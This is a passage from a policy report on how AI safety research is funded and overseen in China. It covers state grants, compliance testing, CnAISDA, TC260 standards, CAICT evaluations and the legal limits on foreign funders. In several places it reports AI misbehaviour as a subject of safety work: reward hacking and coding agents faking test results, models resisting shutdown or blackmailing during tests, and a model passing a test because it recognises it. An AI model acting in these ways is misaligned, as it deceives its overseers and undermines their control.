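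Other research directions in the same call could add to the risks that alignment researchers study. Shanghai wanted agents that plan long tasks with "a higher level of autonomy", and models that keep evolving on their own. A safety team could apply to study how to keep such a model under control, but the stated objective was to make the evolution work. Winning teams must also agree with Shanghai AI Laboratory on deliverables and measures of success, or lose the grant.

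The national government funds AI research through a larger channel, a major science and technology programme on next-generation AI. Its first open call of 2026 allowed projects with up to five parts and ten institutions. The public notice, NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026), doesn't show whether safety is among the topics, because applicants must log in to see the list. According to the notice, the state allows foreign scientists to lead projects if a mainland institution employs them and documents the job.

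These sums are small beside what cities spend on computing for companies. In March 2025 Shenzhen gave about 40 firms a first batch of AI-training vouchers worth nearly 200 million yuan in total, and Hangzhou's voucher programme is worth 250 million yuan a year, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. Shenzhen's first batch alone was worth more than three times NSFC's entire 2025 round on explainable AI. A company could use some of that computing for safety tests, but it would then have less for improving its product.

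### Laboratories with their own budgets

Public laboratories can pay for safety research without waiting for a call for proposals that mentions it. Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most important example. It trains its own large models, so its safety researchers can examine a model's internal activity and compare versions saved during training, which a university team can't do if it can only send questions to a finished chatbot.

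*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory initiative called AI45, which covers interpretability, robots and the safety of AI used in science. Triolo thinks the laboratory increasingly treats safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development. He bases this partly on a conference presentation by its director, Zhou Bowen, who had an incentive to present the work favorably. But the laboratory's safety papers are evidence that its commitment goes beyond presentations.

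The value of this support is hard to estimate because the engineers who build a model also learn how to test it, and both jobs use the same computers. If a researcher spends the morning making an agent better at using software and the afternoon checking whether it ignores a stop command, an accountant could record her salary as spending on either development or safety. A laboratory can also move staff into or out of safety work without announcing a grant.

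### What companies have to buy

Companies pay to comply with AI rules. Before launching a chatbot for the Chinese public, a company must test the model and file it with the CAC. It must also label AI-generated content. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, discusses both duties in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. The company can hire staff for this work or pay an outside firm, and either way the rules create jobs that don't need grant funding.

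Much of the work consists of writing questions and checking answers. China Media Project reports that the required bank of at least 2,000 test questions must cover every type of content a service generates, in every language it supports. A Hangzhou company whose assistant writes and draws in Chinese and English, for example, would need questions for text and pictures in both languages, and more if it added video or Thai. Its staff would have to refresh the questions monthly and keep up with what officials currently consider sensitive. Its engineers would then have to correct the model when it gave a forbidden answer.

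The rules direct this spending towards problems that regulators already know about. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that the final versions of the country's first national AI security standards, like the drafts, focus on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks. A company can therefore satisfy its examiners without checking whether its model would resist being switched off.

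Some compliance spending helps frontier safety. An employee who looks for prompts that trick a model into political commentary learns methods that can also extract instructions for making nerve gas. The same employee could later test an agent for deception. But a question bank measures only what a model says during the test, so a model that behaves well because it recognises the test would pass. The company also has little reason to keep spending once the regulator is satisfied.

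Graylin formed the same impression of the companies' motives at the World AI Conference in July 2026. Graylin and colleagues report that China's frontier laboratories generally treat safety as "a compliance obligation rather than an independent research priority". Developers follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. Loss of control is largely absent from their priorities, though some specialised safety institutions pay it more attention.

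This finding rests on conversations with people Graylin doesn't name, not on company budgets. Several of them were also arguing against American chip controls, which they said harm safety because laboratories short of computing power are more likely to skimp on it. The argument is plausible, since testing uses computers that a company could otherwise use for training, but it also suits firms that want the controls lifted. Extra chips would help safety only if companies used them for safety work.

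Some safety work in China also appears to go beyond what regulators' lists of forbidden topics can explain. In October 2026 *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing its task, and steps to curb the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi model. Commercial interest explains at least the first, because customers won't pay for a coding agent that fakes its test results. A company could therefore support a project on reward hacking without being persuaded that AI might escape human control.

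The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents could change which safety work companies pay for. If the CAC enforced them as strictly as it checks models' answers to political questions, every large developer would need people who know how to contain agents. Until then, a manager with a fixed safety budget will sensibly spend it on the political test, which can delay a launch.

### More papers, but not necessarily more money

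Chinese researchers are publishing far more on frontier AI safety than they were two years ago. Concordia AI's monthly tally rose from about 36 papers in June 2025 to 57 the following April, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). In May 2024, Concordia AI put the figure at nearly 15 a month. Monthly counts vary, partly because researchers rush to meet conference deadlines, but deadlines alone are unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold rise.

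Concordia AI's July 2026 report identified 28 key research groups, up from 11 in the 2024 edition. Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write roughly one paper in ten. Twenty of the 28 groups were at universities, so most are in institutions where the state already pays many of the salaries and officials already have contacts.

These numbers are a poor measure of how much money safety research receives. A professor on a university salary can write a safety paper with two students and no dedicated grant, while another can spend a million yuan on a failed experiment and publish nothing. A grant for explainable AI in chemistry may produce a method that the researchers later present as a safety tool. AI systems now help with coding and writing, so a team can publish more on the same budget. A company also pays the employee who updates its question bank every month, and that employee may never write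 a paper.

Researchers do some safety work without enough funding, and any survey of the field would count the resulting papers in full. Fu Jie, then a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, worked on interpretability, the study of how models reach their decisions. He told Sixth Tone in early 2024 that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety research, partly because he couldn't get enough funding, especially from industry. He said many colleagues relied on "self-motivation or voluntary investment of their time and effort".

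By October 2026, funding had become a separate topic of discussion. *AI Safety in China* listed "AI safety funding" among the topics of its 15 October issue. On 5 October, Nick Corvino had written in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers had "basically no money", according to EconoTimes. His claim is consistent with a rising number of papers, because most of the groups that Concordia AI counted are not independent.

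### A rough estimate of NSFC's share

NSFC budgeted 41.86 billion yuan for science grants in 2026, an increase of about 6%, CGTN (2026) reported. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 guide on explainable AI has a research direction named after safety or alignment, so that programme has no safety grants on a strict count. A looser count includes grants that an alignment researcher might plausibly have used.

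The projects from the 2025 round are the ones to count, because their research began in 2026. If NSFC spreads the cultivation grants evenly over that type's five directions, six of the 15 fall under the two useful ones, deep learning theory and large models. We can add one key support grant for logic and deep learning, and one integration grant for the model with separate memory. Dividing each sum by the length of the grant gives the cost for one year:

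- Six cultivation grants: 6 × 400,000 ÷ 3 = 0.8 million yuan.
- One key support grant: 3 million ÷ 4 = 0.75 million yuan.
- One integration grant: 8–12 million ÷ 4 = 2–3 million yuan.

The total is about 3.6 to 4.6 million yuan a year, or roughly 0.01% of the 41.86 billion yuan budget. If we counted the entire round, including the work on cells and metals, the total would be 12.5 to 15.5 million yuan a year, still under 0.04% of the budget.

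The looser count is generous, since the winners may have no interest in safety, but it also leaves out a lot. NSFC supports 18 categories of programme, and in many of them scientists propose their own subjects, so an ordinary grant could fund a study of deceptive models under a title that doesn't mention safety. Suppose each of the 20 university groups held five such grants, each worth 500,000 yuan over four years. That would add 12.5 million yuan a year, raising the total to about 0.04% of the budget. Even if there were twice as many such grants, NSFC would be spending less than 0.1% of its budget on safety.

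The percentage is low partly because NSFC funds medicine, chemistry and physics as well as AI, so it is not comparable with the targets that Chinese experts have proposed for AI spending. In November 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the governance scholar Xue Lan signed a call for a third of AI research and development funding to go to safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former Baidu executive, suggested 10% of capital. Judging progress towards either target would require figures for total AI research spending and for the part spent on safety, including inside companies.

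NSFC grants are also just one source of state money. The estimate excludes the major programme on next-generation AI, city grants, the running costs of public laboratories and professors' ordinary salaries. The number of papers suggests that these other sources matter a great deal. At April's rate, Chinese researchers would publish about 680 frontier safety papers a year. Divided among them, even the higher figure of 4.6 million yuan would come to less than 7,000 yuan (about $1,000) per paper, which wouldn't pay a graduate researcher for a month at Lao Mein's rate.

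Someone else must therefore pay most of the cost, and for the university groups that is most likely the university. A donor who offered to fund a professor's experiments would be adding a little to a larger sum that a Chinese institution already provides. The university's administrators would probably be the first to ask where the money came from.

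## State-backed safety bodies and what official backing gave them

Officials can back safety work without funding it, by giving researchers a title, a seat on a committee or the right to speak for China. The value of this backing varies widely. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) gained standing abroad and access to officials, but no authority over Chinese AI companies. A standards committee and a ministry's test laboratory have far more influence over what those companies do.

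### From a few worried scientists to a launch in Paris

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces CnAISDA to a small group of Chinese scientists who were worried about catastrophic AI risks by the late 2010s. Their concern first reached policy in a mild form. In 2019 Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led the drafting of principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who also advises the State Council, chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that in 2021 published ethical norms asking for AI to stay under human control at all times.

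Foreign meetings then made the subject respectable. In May 2023 leading Chinese academics and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That October Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), helped start a series of dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) describes the dialogues' fifth meeting, held in London in April 2026, where the scientists warned that groups with little technical skill might master some state-level cyberattacks within a year.

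The most useful meeting for the Chinese experts was the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain invited China despite considerable controversy, and China signed a declaration that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. At the same summit, Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. Chinese scientists who feared extinction then had an obvious request to make of a ministry, because they could point out that Britain and the United States each had an institute and China had none.

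The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute came up publicly in June 2024, when several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference welcomed it. A month later the Central Committee called for an AI safety supervision system, which some people took as a sign that the leadership might be receptive to the idea. A senior official from Jiangsu province then wrote in People's Daily that building this system required research on "frontier safety technology".

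Several groups that wanted to be recognized as China's AI safety institute founded institutions in Beijing and Shanghai and put up websites claiming to represent it. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had briefed the UN Security Council on AI, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". This is a literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA later used, so the official plan may already have been under way.

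Meanwhile, the existing AI safety institutes had formed an international network without China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published days before the Paris AI Action Summit, interpreted the new body as a way for China to take part in international discussions of AI safety. Canada, France and India had also shown that a country could form an institute by joining existing organisations, which suited Beijing because it no longer had to choose among rival domestic organisations.

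CnAISDA debuted at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led China's delegation as Xi's special envoy, but according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, the officials kept a low profile and research institutions announced the new body. Fu Ying presented it as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes and wrote that it had government support. CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suspect that the founders had two audiences in mind.

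### What CnAISDA got, and what it didn't

For five months, the only public evidence that the government supported CnAISDA was its founders' word. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under the NDRC, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), this was the first public confirmation by an official. His remark fits what Sheehan had heard about the NDRC's role, but it is not a legal mandate, and companies and foreign partners cannot tell from it what CnAISDA may do.

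The backing did bring access. CnAISDA organised one of the two plenary sessions at the same conference. It was the event's first plenary on safety, and Shanghai's executive vice mayor opened it. At the session, CAICT's head warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Shortly before the conference, Yao and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton met Shanghai's Party secretary, who sits on the Politburo.

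CnAISDA can't take much credit for that meeting, though. Yao already had a public letter from Xi praising his scientific work, Xue advised the cabinet, and Fu had spent much of her career among senior diplomats. CnAISDA probably gained more access from them than it gave them. It did give them a name under which they could meet foreign institutes as counterparts instead of as individual professors.

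CnAISDA received no mandate to test models. Britain's institute examines models from the leading companies, and it started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers in late 2025 by the same three researchers, found that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua.

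CnAISDA has since become more active, but it is still the same kind of body. In July 2026 it organised a closed-door evening on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), more than 70 people came, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, India and other countries and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao warned of misuse, of losing control of AI over long tasks, and of "cognitive erosion". He also presented a system for evaluating frontier models automatically, but it belonged to his team at Tsinghua, not to CnAISDA. The account describes CnAISDA as a collaborative network "representing China" in exchanges with foreign safety bodies and mentions no power to inspect anyone.

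### A committee that can write binding rules

TC260 created a working group for AI safety on 20 March 2026. Until then AI had shared a group with quantum computing and other new technologies, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The new group, WG9, is to propose a system of AI safety standards and then write the standards. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory.

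Zhou, who leads the group, is a scientist, but the four vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry, a state centre that evaluates the security of information technology, and CAICT. A proposal on deceptive models therefore has to make sense to people who work on hacking and crime.

Membership is fairly open. On the day TC260 announced the group, it publicly invited organisations to join, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026). By April the group had 89 members, including the Chinese units of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens (SESEC, *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026*, 2026). Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended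 a meeting in May to discuss 16 proposed national standards.

Two of the group's projects are mandatory standards, which bind companies whether or not a customer asks about them. The CAC proposed one, on AI agents, and China Mobile, a telecoms company, is leading the drafting. Developers would have to keep logs, block abnormal behaviour, provide an emergency shutdown and let people intervene in high-risk operations. Alignment researchers would want much the same requirements. However, an engineer can install a shutdown button without solving the harder problem of finding out whether a future model would try to stop anyone pressing it.

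Some of those involved oppose making the agent standard mandatory. According to SESEC, they complain that nobody has settled what counts as an agent, that the technology is immature, and that early rules could hinder innovation. The other mandatory standard covers AI companions, and the group's leaders expect approval in April 2027.

AI agents moved up the agenda because of OpenClaw, an agent that spread rapidly through China in early 2026. It prompted more agencies to act, and more quickly, than any hypothetical risk has. MIIT issued a warning through its vulnerability database in February, the emergency team followed in March, and a week later the MSS published a user guide called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual".

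Zhou's interest in frontier risk has so far affected speeches more than the work plan. At the group's first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's priorities for 2026, published four days later, include agent safety and guardrails, risk grading, AI companions and data protection, but have no separate heading for frontier models. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) finds that most of the 11 threats in a 90-page TC260 report on agents are near-term, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, although the report also recommends limits on how independently an agent may act.

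### CAICT tests models and withholds most of the names

CAICT has engineers who regularly test Chinese models, which CnAISDA lacks. It recruits companies through an industry alliance, and participation is voluntary. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), companies could register for the 2026 round in June and July, and CAICT would then issue certificates and publicise the results. A company has a commercial reason to take part if buyers value the certificate.

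CAICT's July 2025 test of 15 coding models covered nine from Alibaba, four from Z.AI and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", the mildest category. It anonymised most of its results, and the totals don't show which company made the two high-risk models. They do show that at least five of Alibaba's nine models were medium or high risk, because eleven models received those ratings and Z.AI and DeepSeek supplied only six between them.

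CAICT sometimes names a Chinese model. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found that 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories. But it attributed a more alarming result, a 200% rise in harmful output when testers tried to manipulate a model, only to "a domestic reasoning large model". CAICT's January 2026 report is more open about foreign companies, naming OpenAI's models in its account of systems that resist shutdown and Anthropic's in its account of blackmail during testing.

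CAICT may withhold names because companies would stop volunteering if a bad score drove customers away. Without names, a bank choosing a coding assistant can't use the ratings to avoid the two high-risk models. Companies rarely publish safety results themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31, or 3.6%. Only nine had results at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests in private.

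Jeffrey Ding has withdrawn his suggestion that CAICT's benchmark was shrinking, writing in ChinAI that he had missed the coding tests. In February 2026 CAICT released a second version of the benchmark, which adds tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. The first results that year, however, covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents seldom produced harmful text but often failed to refuse unsafe tasks. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would run the rest.

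A second institute under MIIT, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, is now building its own benchmark. The journalist Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that in July 2026 it invited companies and experts to help. Applications apparently closed the day after the notice appeared, so anyone who hadn't expected it had little chance to apply.

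The benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Deception and loss of control are not among these six dimensions. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, and the 2025 standards for generative AI also list 31 risks. If the two lists are the same, "value alignment" will largely mean alignment with official values.

MIIT has two institutes working on overlapping tests, even as CAICT was complaining that the industry had no agreed benchmark and that nobody could compare results across institutions. Cities are also setting up testing bodies. The Beijing government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026) announced one in March. Several official bodies might use a researcher's good new test, but the researcher would also face several official competitors.

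### Did Beijing mainly want a voice abroad?

Singer and colleagues argue that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and only secondarily because it feared catastrophe. CnAISDA's history supports this view. It started in Paris, with an English-only website, after other countries had formed a group without China. Seventeen months later, its main publicised activity was still a meeting with foreigners.

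The evidence that the government wants more than a voice in AI safety discussions abroad comes mostly from outside CnAISDA. The Central Committee called for an AI safety supervision system seven months before the Paris AI summit, in a document for domestic officials. The government had no need to issue that call, or to let the CAC propose a mandatory standard that includes an emergency shutdown, if it only wanted a voice abroad.

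CnAISDA's website lists Zhou Bowen and CAICT's Wei Kai among its leaders, and they are now also chair and vice-chair of TC260's working group. At CnAISDA's July 2026 evening event, a researcher from Zhou's laboratory presented a model for grading an organisation's "safety capability maturity", a subject on TC260's priority list for the year. Singer and colleagues had predicted that CnAISDA would matter mainly by strengthening its members. These appointments are consistent with that prediction, although Zhou's laboratory was important enough to earn him the post without CnAISDA.

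CnAISDA has done a little domestic work. At its 2025 plenary, it released updated voluntary safety commitments for Chinese AI companies, which CAICT had drafted and 22 companies have signed. The new text includes a commitment to prevent risks in "frontier fields" but doesn't define those risks. DeepSeek, which signed the original version in 2024, was missing from the second round, according to AI Frontiers.

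In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding countries (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). This gives Beijing a much larger platform, so it no longer depends on CnAISDA for an international voice. But the new body's founders include Russia, Pakistan and Brazil, while CnAISDA talks to people from Britain and the United States, so Beijing may want a separate body for each audience.

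Carnegie's explanation is convincing for CnAISDA but too narrow for the state as a whole. Beijing appears to have divided the work, with CnAISDA meeting foreigners while TC260 and CAICT deal with companies. The Carnegie researchers wrote in 2025 that a domestic role for CnAISDA would be stronger evidence that leaders cared about frontier risk. CnAISDA still has no such role, but two of its leading members have taken on domestic roles elsewhere. But most of their domestic work concerns agents and companion apps already on the market, so it is better evidence of concern about unreliable products than about catastrophe.

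### Who must vouch, and what is left for outsiders

The idea was repeated by people of increasing standing. Scientists raised it, a Turing Award winner and a former vice minister presented it abroad, the Central Committee supplied a phrase that could justify it, and an NDRC official confirmed the government's support. Fifteen months passed between Bletchley and Paris, but Fu and Xue had already been working on the subject for years. Foreigners contributed a model to copy and meetings worth attending, but they could not have supplied the people who vouched for the idea in Beijing.

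The scientist Zeng Yi could not claim official status alone, even though he had a network, a platform at the United Nations and a seat on a national AI governance committee. The official safety body included his employer as one of eight named founding institutions and put its office at Tsinghua.

The state has kept the tasks that carry authority, and outsiders have found room around them.

| Task | Who does it | What an outsider can offer |
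|---|---|---|
| Speaking for China to foreign safety institutes | CnAISDA | Contacts, workshops, research to discuss |
| Deciding what companies must do | The CAC and other regulators, often through TC260's standards | Comments and draft text, as a working group member |
| Testing models and issuing certificates | CAICT and other official institutes | New test methods, security flaws, technical staff |

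Concordia AI joined TC260's working group and helped Shanghai AI Laboratory write a framework for managing frontier risks. Researchers from two universities worked with CAICT to disclose and patch a flaw in OpenClaw. Foreign work can also enter a state laboratory as software. Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, a testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute, when it evaluated frontier risks in 2025.

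Independent testers could in principle find paid work in China. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards let developers commission safety assessments from third parties and include a role for outside bodies in auditing open models. But CAICT, a state institute, may compete for the same business. Under rules from April 2026, universities and companies can outsource AI ethics reviews to service centres. CAICT plans to help write the supporting standards and has signalled that it may set up a centre itself.

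Foreign-owned organisations can join the working group, and Microsoft and Siemens both have places in it. Both take part through their Chinese businesses and sell products that the standards will govern. A foreign foundation that wants to fund safety research has no product to sell and often no legal presence in China.

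## What Chinese law allows a foreign funder to do

The Overseas NGO Law, in force since January 2017, lets a foreign foundation pay for research in mainland China under its own name either through a registered office or through a time-limited project with a Chinese partner. Both must be filed with the police. Fellowships held abroad and exchanges between universities fall partly or wholly outside that law. Laws on espionage, data and technology exports apply to the research itself, whoever pays for it.

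The NGO law applies to foundations, think tanks and other nonprofits from outside mainland China, including those from Hong Kong. The official English text, published by Beijing's police, lists science and education among the fields open to these groups. The law has no provisions specific to AI safety.

The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, was the law's main drafter. The legislature's standing committee passed it in April 2016 by 147 votes to one, with one abstention, according to NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Managing the Activities*. ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law* concludes from Party and State Council discussions that Beijing treats foreign NGOs mainly as a security matter and only secondarily as part of civil society. This helps explain why a foundation has to describe its plans for neural-network research to the police.

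### Registering an office

A foundation that wants a permanent presence goes through these steps:

1. It checks that it qualifies. It must have worked abroad for more than two years, have a public-benefit purpose in its articles and be able to bear civil liability.
2. It finds a professional supervisory unit, the Chinese official body that must sponsor it. The police publish a directory of bodies that can take this role.
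3. Within 30 days of the unit's approval, it applies to the police with proof of premises, evidence of where its money comes from, and the CV and criminal-record statement of the person who will run the office.
4. The police decide within 60 days and may ask experts to assess the application.
5. The new office registers for tax, opens a bank account and gives the account details to the police.

The second step is the most likely to fail. The law does not require any organization to act as a supervisory unit or set a deadline for answering a request. A unit that accepts has to comment on the office's annual reports, oversee its activities and help the police investigate if something goes wrong. It also takes on risk, because an official at a science commission who agreed to sponsor an American AI foundation would gain little from successful grants and would have to explain any that went badly.

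By 31 December each year, a registered office must send its supervisory unit a plan for the next year's projects and spending. Once the unit approves the plan, the office has ten days to file it with the police. By 31 January the office must send the unit a report on the year just ended, with accounts audited by a mainland firm. It must submit this report to the police by 31 March, and the public can read it on a government website. The office must also tell the unit and the police who its staff are. It can't raise money or recruit members on the mainland, and it normally can't open branches.

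In return, the foundation can spend money through its own Chinese account for years, within the field and region listed on its certificate. A foundation planning a decade of grants might find that worth the effort.

### Filing a temporary activity

A foreign foundation without an office in China can work through a Chinese partner. The law recognises state bodies, official mass organisations, public institutions (including public universities) and registered social organisations as partners. Companies don't qualify, which excludes any small research group that registered as a company because registering as a nonprofit is harder.

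The partner obtains whatever approvals state rules require and then files with the local police at least 15 days before the activity starts. The filing includes its agreement with the foundation, the project's purpose, place and dates, and the source of the money. All the money must go through the partner's bank account, and the partner must keep separate books for it. A temporary activity can last up to a year, and the partner must file again to continue it beyond that. Within 30 days after the activity ends, the foundation and the partner must report to the police on what they did and what they spent.

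Formally, the police receive a filing rather than grant a permit, but they must tell the partner to stop immediately if they think the activity breaches Article 5. That article forbids overseas groups to threaten national security or harm "national and social interests", and to carry out or finance political or profit-making activities. The law defines none of these terms. It would be hard to call a study of a model's neurons political, but much easier to apply the word to a campaign for a pause in training frontier models, even if the same foundation funded both as one programme.

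### What the law forbids

A foundation without an office or a filing may not act on the mainland. It also may not "entrust or finance" an organisation or individual there to act on its behalf, openly or covertly, so it can't avoid the rule by wiring money to a researcher's personal account. The ban has no minimum amount, so a $2,000 stipend to a student in Hefei could break it.

Whether a given payment counts is less clear. Someone paid a salary to carry out the foundation's research agenda appears to be acting on its behalf. A prize for a paper the student has already published looks more like a gift, but the law contains no exception for prizes, and the police would make the initial decision.

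| Breach | What the authorities can do |
|---|---|
| Late reports, payments through the wrong account, work outside the registered field | Warn the group or order it to stop, and confiscate illegal gains. In serious cases, suspend its registration or prohibit the activity. |
| Acting, or paying others to act, with no office and no filing | Ban the activity, confiscate illegal gains and property, and warn those responsible. In serious cases, detain them for up to ten days. |
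| Political activity, illegally obtaining state secrets, endangering national security | Suspend registration or prohibit the activity, and detain those responsible for up to 15 days if no crime occurred. Prosecute them if one did. |

If the police prohibit a foundation's activities, it can't register an office or run a temporary activity for five years. For the breaches in the last row, the Ministry of Public Security can put it on a list of unwelcome groups and bar it permanently.

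Chinese recipients who knowingly take money from an unregistered foundation face the same penalties as the foundation. Its officers are probably in California, but the researcher is in Beijing, where the police can search her laboratory, copy her files and look at her bank account. If a funder treats a missing filing as a technicality, the researcher therefore bears most of the risk, including the risk of being detained.

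### How far universities are exempt

Article 53 exempts some academic exchange from these procedures. When overseas schools, hospitals, academic organisations and research institutes in natural science and engineering cooperate with similar bodies on the mainland, they follow "relevant regulations of the State" instead. For a Chinese university, that means its own rules on foreign cooperation and those of the authorities above it. An American laboratory and a Chinese one can therefore plan experiments and write a paper together without filing with the police.

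Foundations are not on the list, and a foundation's grant doesn't become exempt because a university receives it. Peking University's research office keeps a copy of the NGO law, titled *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administration of Activities*, among its pages on managing international scientific cooperation, so the university's administrators evidently expect the law to cover some projects.

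It is unclear whether the exemption covers nonprofits that do their own research. For example, a Berkeley nonprofit that employs twenty interpretability researchers and also makes grants could argue that it is an engineering research institute or an academic organisation, and the law defines neither term. The argument would be stronger for a joint experiment staffed by both sides than for a payment. Article 5 still applies to exempt exchanges, so one that harms "national and social interests" can lead to prosecution.

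### What a Chinese donor can do

The NGO law does not apply to private Chinese donors. Under the Charity Law, promoting science is a charitable purpose, and donors can give through a charity or directly to a beneficiary. For example, a software founder in Hangzhou could give 3 million yuan to a university's foundation for a safety laboratory without anyone having to file anything with the police.

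A foreign foundation can't avoid scrutiny by routing its money through a Chinese charity. The 2023 amendment to China's Charity Law, in force since September 2024, requires charitable work to uphold the Party's leadership. It also requires charities that accept foreign donations or work with foreign partners to complete any approval and filing procedures set by other state rules.

A donor who wants to create a new foundation faces further rules. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that revised regulations on foundations will take effect on 1 January 2027. They place foundations' work under Party leadership and strengthen the requirements for Party-building, which means organising Party activity inside an institution. The justice and civil affairs ministries say in their official explanation that founders may register directly only in certain relief fields: poverty, old age and disability, illness,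 help for orphans and students, and disasters. Scientific research is not among these fields, so the founder of a Chinese AI safety foundation would need a supervisory unit to review the plan before registration, much as a foreigner would.

The regulations also limit what a technology executive could do with such a foundation. The foundation may not give donors anything in return or fund profit-making activity, according to the ministries and a report in Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), *《基金会管理条例》明年1月1日起施行* (2026). It would also have to disclose information about its work and keep track of each project. An executive's foundation could pay a university to study deceptive models in general, but it would probably break the rules if it paid the university to fix the executive's own chatbot.

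### When research material becomes a security matter

A revision of the Counter-Espionage Law that took effect on 1 July 2023 widened the range of material that can turn an exchange into an espionage case. As well as state secrets and intelligence, the law protects any other "document, data, material or article related to national security or interests", in the official translation published by China Daily, *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023). The law firm Pillsbury reads this as giving such information the same protection as state secrets.

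The last few words of the quoted clause make it broad. The American government's counterintelligence centre (NCSC 2023) warned academics and researchers that the law leaves its key terms undefined and that almost any data could qualify. The centre's job is to warn Americans about foreign intelligence services, so it had reason to stress the worst case, but the clause supports its reading.

The MSS responded to this kind of criticism in October 2023 by saying that the law aimed at a very small number of illegal acts, according to Global Times' *National security authorities refute speculations that China's Counter-Espionage Law poses data security* (2023). The law's text partly supports this. An offence under this clause requires more than material related to national interests. Someone must also steal it, spy it out, or illegally buy or provide it, or else induce an official to turn against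 the country. Downloading a public model and reading its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) involves none of these acts.

The people exchanging the data have to judge whether doing so is legal beforehand, without knowing how the police and the MSS will judge it afterwards. An American funder might ask a Chinese team for the code behind a published paper, or it might ask which AI systems manage the power grid in Hebei, how often they fail and who supplies them. Either request could be for a report on AI safety. A security officer would have little interest in the code, but could easily find that the request about the grid broke the law.

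Investigators also have wide powers before proving an offence. They can inspect electronic equipment, obtain documents and data, summon people and make inquiries about property, according to China Justice Observer. Article 41, in China Daily's translation, requires telecoms and internet companies to help them. Even an investigation that ended without charges could leave a laboratory without its computers for weeks.

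### Sending data abroad

Most interpretability data can leave China freely. Under provisions the CAC issued in March 2024, data from academic cooperation is exempt from export requirements if it contains no personal information and no "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security or the economy. When deciding whether to apply for a security assessment, a researcher need not treat data as important unless the authorities have told her it is or have published a notice that covers it.

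Personal information is harder, and safety researchers often want it because real conversations show how a model behaves outside the laboratory. The main thresholds count the people whose information an organisation sends abroad in a calendar year:

| Personal information | Usual requirement |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000 people, nothing sensitive | None of the three export procedures below |
| 100,000 to 1 million people, nothing sensitive | A standard contract filed with the CAC, or certification |
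| Fewer than 10,000 people, sensitive | A standard contract filed with the CAC, or certification |
| More than 1 million people, or at least 10,000 if sensitive | A CAC security assessment |

Suppose a Beijing team collects conversations between 3,000 patients and a medical chatbot and wants to share them with a partner in Boston. Health information is sensitive, so the team needs a contract or certification even for so few patients. If it first removed everything that could identify the patients, the data would no longer be personal information. The team could also keep the conversations in Beijing and send only statistics.

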